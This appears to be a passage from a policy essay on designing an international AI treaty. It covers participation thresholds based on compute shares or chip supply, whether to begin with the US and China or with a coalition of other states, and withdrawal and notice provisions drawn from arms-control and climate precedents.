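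States can show restraint even when a treaty is not in force. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, only North Korea carried out another nuclear test explosion. The other nuclear powers had their own reasons to refrain, including the reaction they could expect from other governments. But because the test-ban treaty has not met its participation threshold, they cannot use it to inspect one another.

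A low threshold can put some pressure on a reluctant state, because the treaty may take effect without it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and was due to take effect on April 29, 1997. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the convention's executive council, and its companies would face restrictions on trade in certain chemicals. The Senate approved the convention on April 24, and the United States ratified it the next day. The deadline could work partly because joining required the United States to give up little more than it already had, since Congress had ordered the American stockpile destroyed in 1985.

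## Whose membership would an AI agreement need, and what if one leaves?

An AI treaty would have to specify whose ratification it needs to take effect. Climate negotiators based this requirement partly on emissions. AI negotiators could name particular states, or base it on shares of the world's compute or control over the chip supply. Each choice gives a veto to different governments.

| What the clause requires | Who could block the treaty alone | Could it start without China? |
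|---|---|---|
| The United States and China, by name | Either one | No |
| States with 55% of AI compute | The United States | Yes |
| States with 95% of AI compute | The United States, China, and any other state with more than 5% | No |
| Producers of 90% of leading AI chips | Taiwan | Yes |
| All makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | The Netherlands | Yes |

The compute rows use estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Under a 55 percent threshold like the Paris Agreement's, the United States could meet the compute requirement alone. All other states together have 28 percent, so they could not meet it without the United States.

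China would get a veto only if the threshold were above 90 percent of compute. But the two rivals together have 82 percent, so a threshold of 95 percent would also require states with 13 of the remaining 18 points. A clause based on compute shares therefore cannot require both rivals to join without making the treaty depend on other countries too.

### Can anyone measure a state's share?

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, so the smuggled chips could be 2 to 9 percent of it, a range nearly as wide as China's total estimated share.

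Negotiators would also have to decide which country a chip belongs to. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia could count toward Malaysia's share or America's. The developer using the chips may be in a third country, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

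Total compute is also a poor measure of frontier development, because most of it probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories. Counting only the compute used to train leading models would fit the treaty's purpose better. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute in a chart the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch's database of notable models. But many developers don't publish their training compute, so governments would base a legal threshold on outsiders' estimates.

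Shares of AI compute also change quickly. Kyoto's negotiators used each country's 1990 emissions, which were still a reasonable guide when the treaty took effect in 2005. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the chips in a fixed baseline would make up 30 percent of the stock after one year and 9 percent after two. If the shares were updated instead, a state could gain or lose a veto while the treaty awaited ratification. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together hold around 11 percent by the end of the decade, enough to block a 90 percent threshold.

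### Should the chipmakers have a veto?

A threshold based on the supply chain would give vetoes to smaller states such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It could also give one to South Korea, whose companies have about 88 percent of the market for the fast memory in AI chips, according to *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). China would have no veto because Huawei produces too little AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026.

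This rule would suit a treaty that denies chips to outsiders, since a ban would do little while a major supplier could still sell. It would work badly for a treaty on mutual restraint, because the limits could take effect without China. Taiwan's veto would also be hard to write into a treaty that China had to sign. Negotiators could instead make the ban depend on a separate inspection agreement with Taiwan, like the one Taiwan has for nuclear material.

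The agreement could also have two thresholds for taking effect, as the Kigali Amendment does for its limits and its trade ban. The limits on AI training could begin once the United States and China had ratified, and the ban on selling chips to non-members could begin once the main suppliers had joined.

The simplest way to bring the limits into force is to name the United States and China as states that must join first. This would give each of them a veto, but they already have one in practice, because neither is likely to accept burdensome limits while the other remains free of them. Naming a third state would give that state a veto too.

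### Who would decide under the existing drafts?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no article on how many states must ratify it before it enters into force, though several of its deadlines run from that date. The agreement could not function without the United States and China, because each has a veto on its Executive Council.

Other members would have little say. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site. The American and Chinese governments could amend the agreement for everyone, but would also fund its regular budget. They could add other states to the council. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large armies and economies to join only if doing so serves their interests.

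The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It gave other states more power. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats on the treaty's 15-member council, and the other ten seats would have been elected. Eight members could have outvoted the United States and China together on most questions, and any member of the treaty could have blocked an amendment to its main text. This might have attracted more small states, but it would have been harder for either country to accept, because other governments could have loosened the limits on the other.

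Scholefield and colleagues also say that their conditional treaty would be effective only if both countries joined. The treaty is easier to join than a halt because the duty to pause begins only when a model fails its safety tests, and a government may expect that none of its own models will ever fail.

The duty to pause applies only to the model that failed. The most capable model is likely to fail first, so the leading state might have to stop while its rival kept working on a slightly weaker one. A participation clause would not prevent this, because both states would already be members. One solution would be to require every member state to pause all models of similar capability when any one model fails.

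### Start with the rivals or with everyone else?

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that nobody else can stop the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint halt would give the two governments perhaps a couple of years to bring other countries into the agreement. It is also easier for two governments to agree on terms than for sixty.

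Scher and colleagues describe one possible path, which they present as a scenario and not a recommendation. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Their governments would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on what their most consequential systems can do, what hardware each runs on and where the data centers are. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps, with other countries joining along the way.

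Washington and Beijing have partly completed the early steps. Besides the AI incident channel, they agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026), neither government has explained how their November understanding on human control of military AI will work. They have not announced any exchange of reports or advance notice of training runs. Progress could also be slow. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

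The case for starting with other states is that they don't have to wait for the United States and China, which would give up the most. A coalition could train inspectors, agree on tests and set up a chip registry, so that a working system would already exist if an accident changed minds in those two governments. It could include the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies supply products essential to the chip industry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a growing literature on whether such "middle powers" can coordinate, and criticism of the theory behind relying on them.

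Such a coalition would have at most 18 percent of the world's AI compute, so limits on its own developers would barely affect the race. It could try to pressure the rivals by withholding equipment, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so Beijing would probably see the coalition as another part of the American export controls. Most of the likely members also depend on the United States for their defense, so they would be reluctant to cut off American companies.

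Broad AI declarations have not brought the United States and China closer to accepting limits. Both were among the 28 participants in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but it was not binding. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused because of its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

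Environmental treaties have followed both sequences. The Paris Agreement is the clearest case of the two powers going first. In November 2014, a year before the Paris conference, President Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together, and in 2016 the two countries joined the agreement on the same day. This helped bring the agreement into force quickly, but the United States later withdrew.

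The Kigali Amendment is the best precedent for a coalition that starts without the major powers. It took effect in 2019 without the United States, China or India, and all three joined within four years. The Kyoto Protocol, a much costlier treaty, also took effect without the United States, which never joined.

A coalition could therefore succeed without the two powers at first if its obligation were easy to meet, such as common testing standards, which they might later adopt. A halt to frontier training would burden them more heavily, more like the Kyoto Protocol, so they would have to be in the agreement from the start.

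A framework convention would combine the two sequences. States would join a broad treaty with general aims and negotiate binding protocols later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset, with deadlines for negotiating them. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, but Kyoto's limits began 16 years after the climate convention of 1992, and a delay that long would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

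### How have other treaties let states leave?

An entry threshold stops protecting members once the treaty is in force, so they also need rules for what happens when a member leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how arms and environmental treaties handle exit. The treaties mostly set out how a state can leave early, and none defines when its purpose has been achieved and it should end.

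| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members do not recognize it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
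| New START (2010) | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year, after four years of obligations | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the treaty's first three years | The United States has left twice |

The nuclear treaties in the table have shorter notice periods than the environmental ones. A government that fears a sudden military threat wants to be able to respond quickly, even though its rival can then leave just as quickly. The nuclear treaties require a departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether events meet that standard.

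A notice period helps the remaining members only if they can use the time. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice with one day left. In 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Would a five-year term work?

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO accept a limit on training compute. Some outsiders could still build frontier AI, though they would be well behind. Members would have no technical way to shut down one another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

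On these assumptions, Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

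The idea comes from the ozone convention, whose members agreed to study the problem before deciding what to restrict. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast to delay the restrictions. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and members would work out later when it was safe to loosen them.

Finke considers several tests of safety. A council of experts might judge the danger accurately, but a government could disagree with it and see its power as a loss of sovereignty. A period without AI accidents would be easier to check, but it would provide little evidence about the more powerful models that the treaty had prevented, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident deliberately. A fixed date would be the easiest to check, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race.

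What happens if members disagree is as important as which test they choose. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends unless the members agree to continue it, so a state that wanted to resume development could end it by refusing. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to loosen them, the most cautious state would have the veto. This would keep the limits in place longer, but a government that was only mildly worried about AI would be less willing to join.

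A fixed compute limit would also weaken over the five years. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the term could achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the beginning.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. Members would need to be free to train larger models before the outsider catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chose four. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent of which had notice periods of four months or less.

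This calculation is more reassuring about outsiders than about members that leave, because a departing great power would already have data centers. At the speeds used earlier for H100 chips, a site with 10,000 of them could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, and one with 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. The departing state could also hire researchers and prepare data before giving notice, so the others might have less time to catch up than the treaty's notice period suggests.

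A four-month notice period is also long for AI. Finke cites an estimate that American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so four months is more than half of that lead. If the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, their combined effect would roughly double in four months and grow about tenfold in a year. A treaty that restricted both would slow this growth among members, but not necessarily among outsiders.

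Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date. A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and it would have much more to lose by leaving. During the notice period, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them unusable. The other members could still act against it after it left, with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

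These terms would strongly deter withdrawal, but only if the other members could enforce them. A small country might give up its chips under pressure from both superpowers, but the United States or China would be unlikely to do so, especially if it was leaving to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew. That would be more credible than a promise to surrender chips later, but a government might refuse to join on those terms.

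### Should one departure release the others?

A treaty could instead suspend its limits for everyone as soon as a key member left. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a state tempted to break a mutual pause gains from doing so only while its rival stays paused. Releasing the rival immediately would remove that gain if the rival then chose to race.

The threat would fail if the rival feared catastrophe so much that it would stay paused even after the treaty released it. A less worried state could foresee this and leave.

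The clause would have to name the states whose departure suspends the limits. Suppose the limits applied only while members held 55 percent of the world's compute. If the United States left, the others would have 28 percent and the limits would lapse. If China left, the remaining members would still have 90 percent, so the United States would stay bound by the limits while China developed frontier AI without them.

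Inspections should continue even if the limits are suspended. If both governments kept exchanging data and admitting inspectors during the notice period, each could see whether the other was preparing to race, and the departing state could change its mind. If the whole treaty ended, they would lose this information when they most needed it.

Members could also raise the limit just enough to match a state outside the treaty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had an "escalator clause" that let members build more warships if an outsider's construction threatened them, and the naval treaty of 1936 had a similar clause. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, Britain, France and the United States used the 1936 clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let members respond to the outsider in Finke's scenario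 without leaving the treaty. But matching an outsider would be riskier with AI than it was with warships, because nobody knows which increase in training compute would produce a model that its developers could not control.
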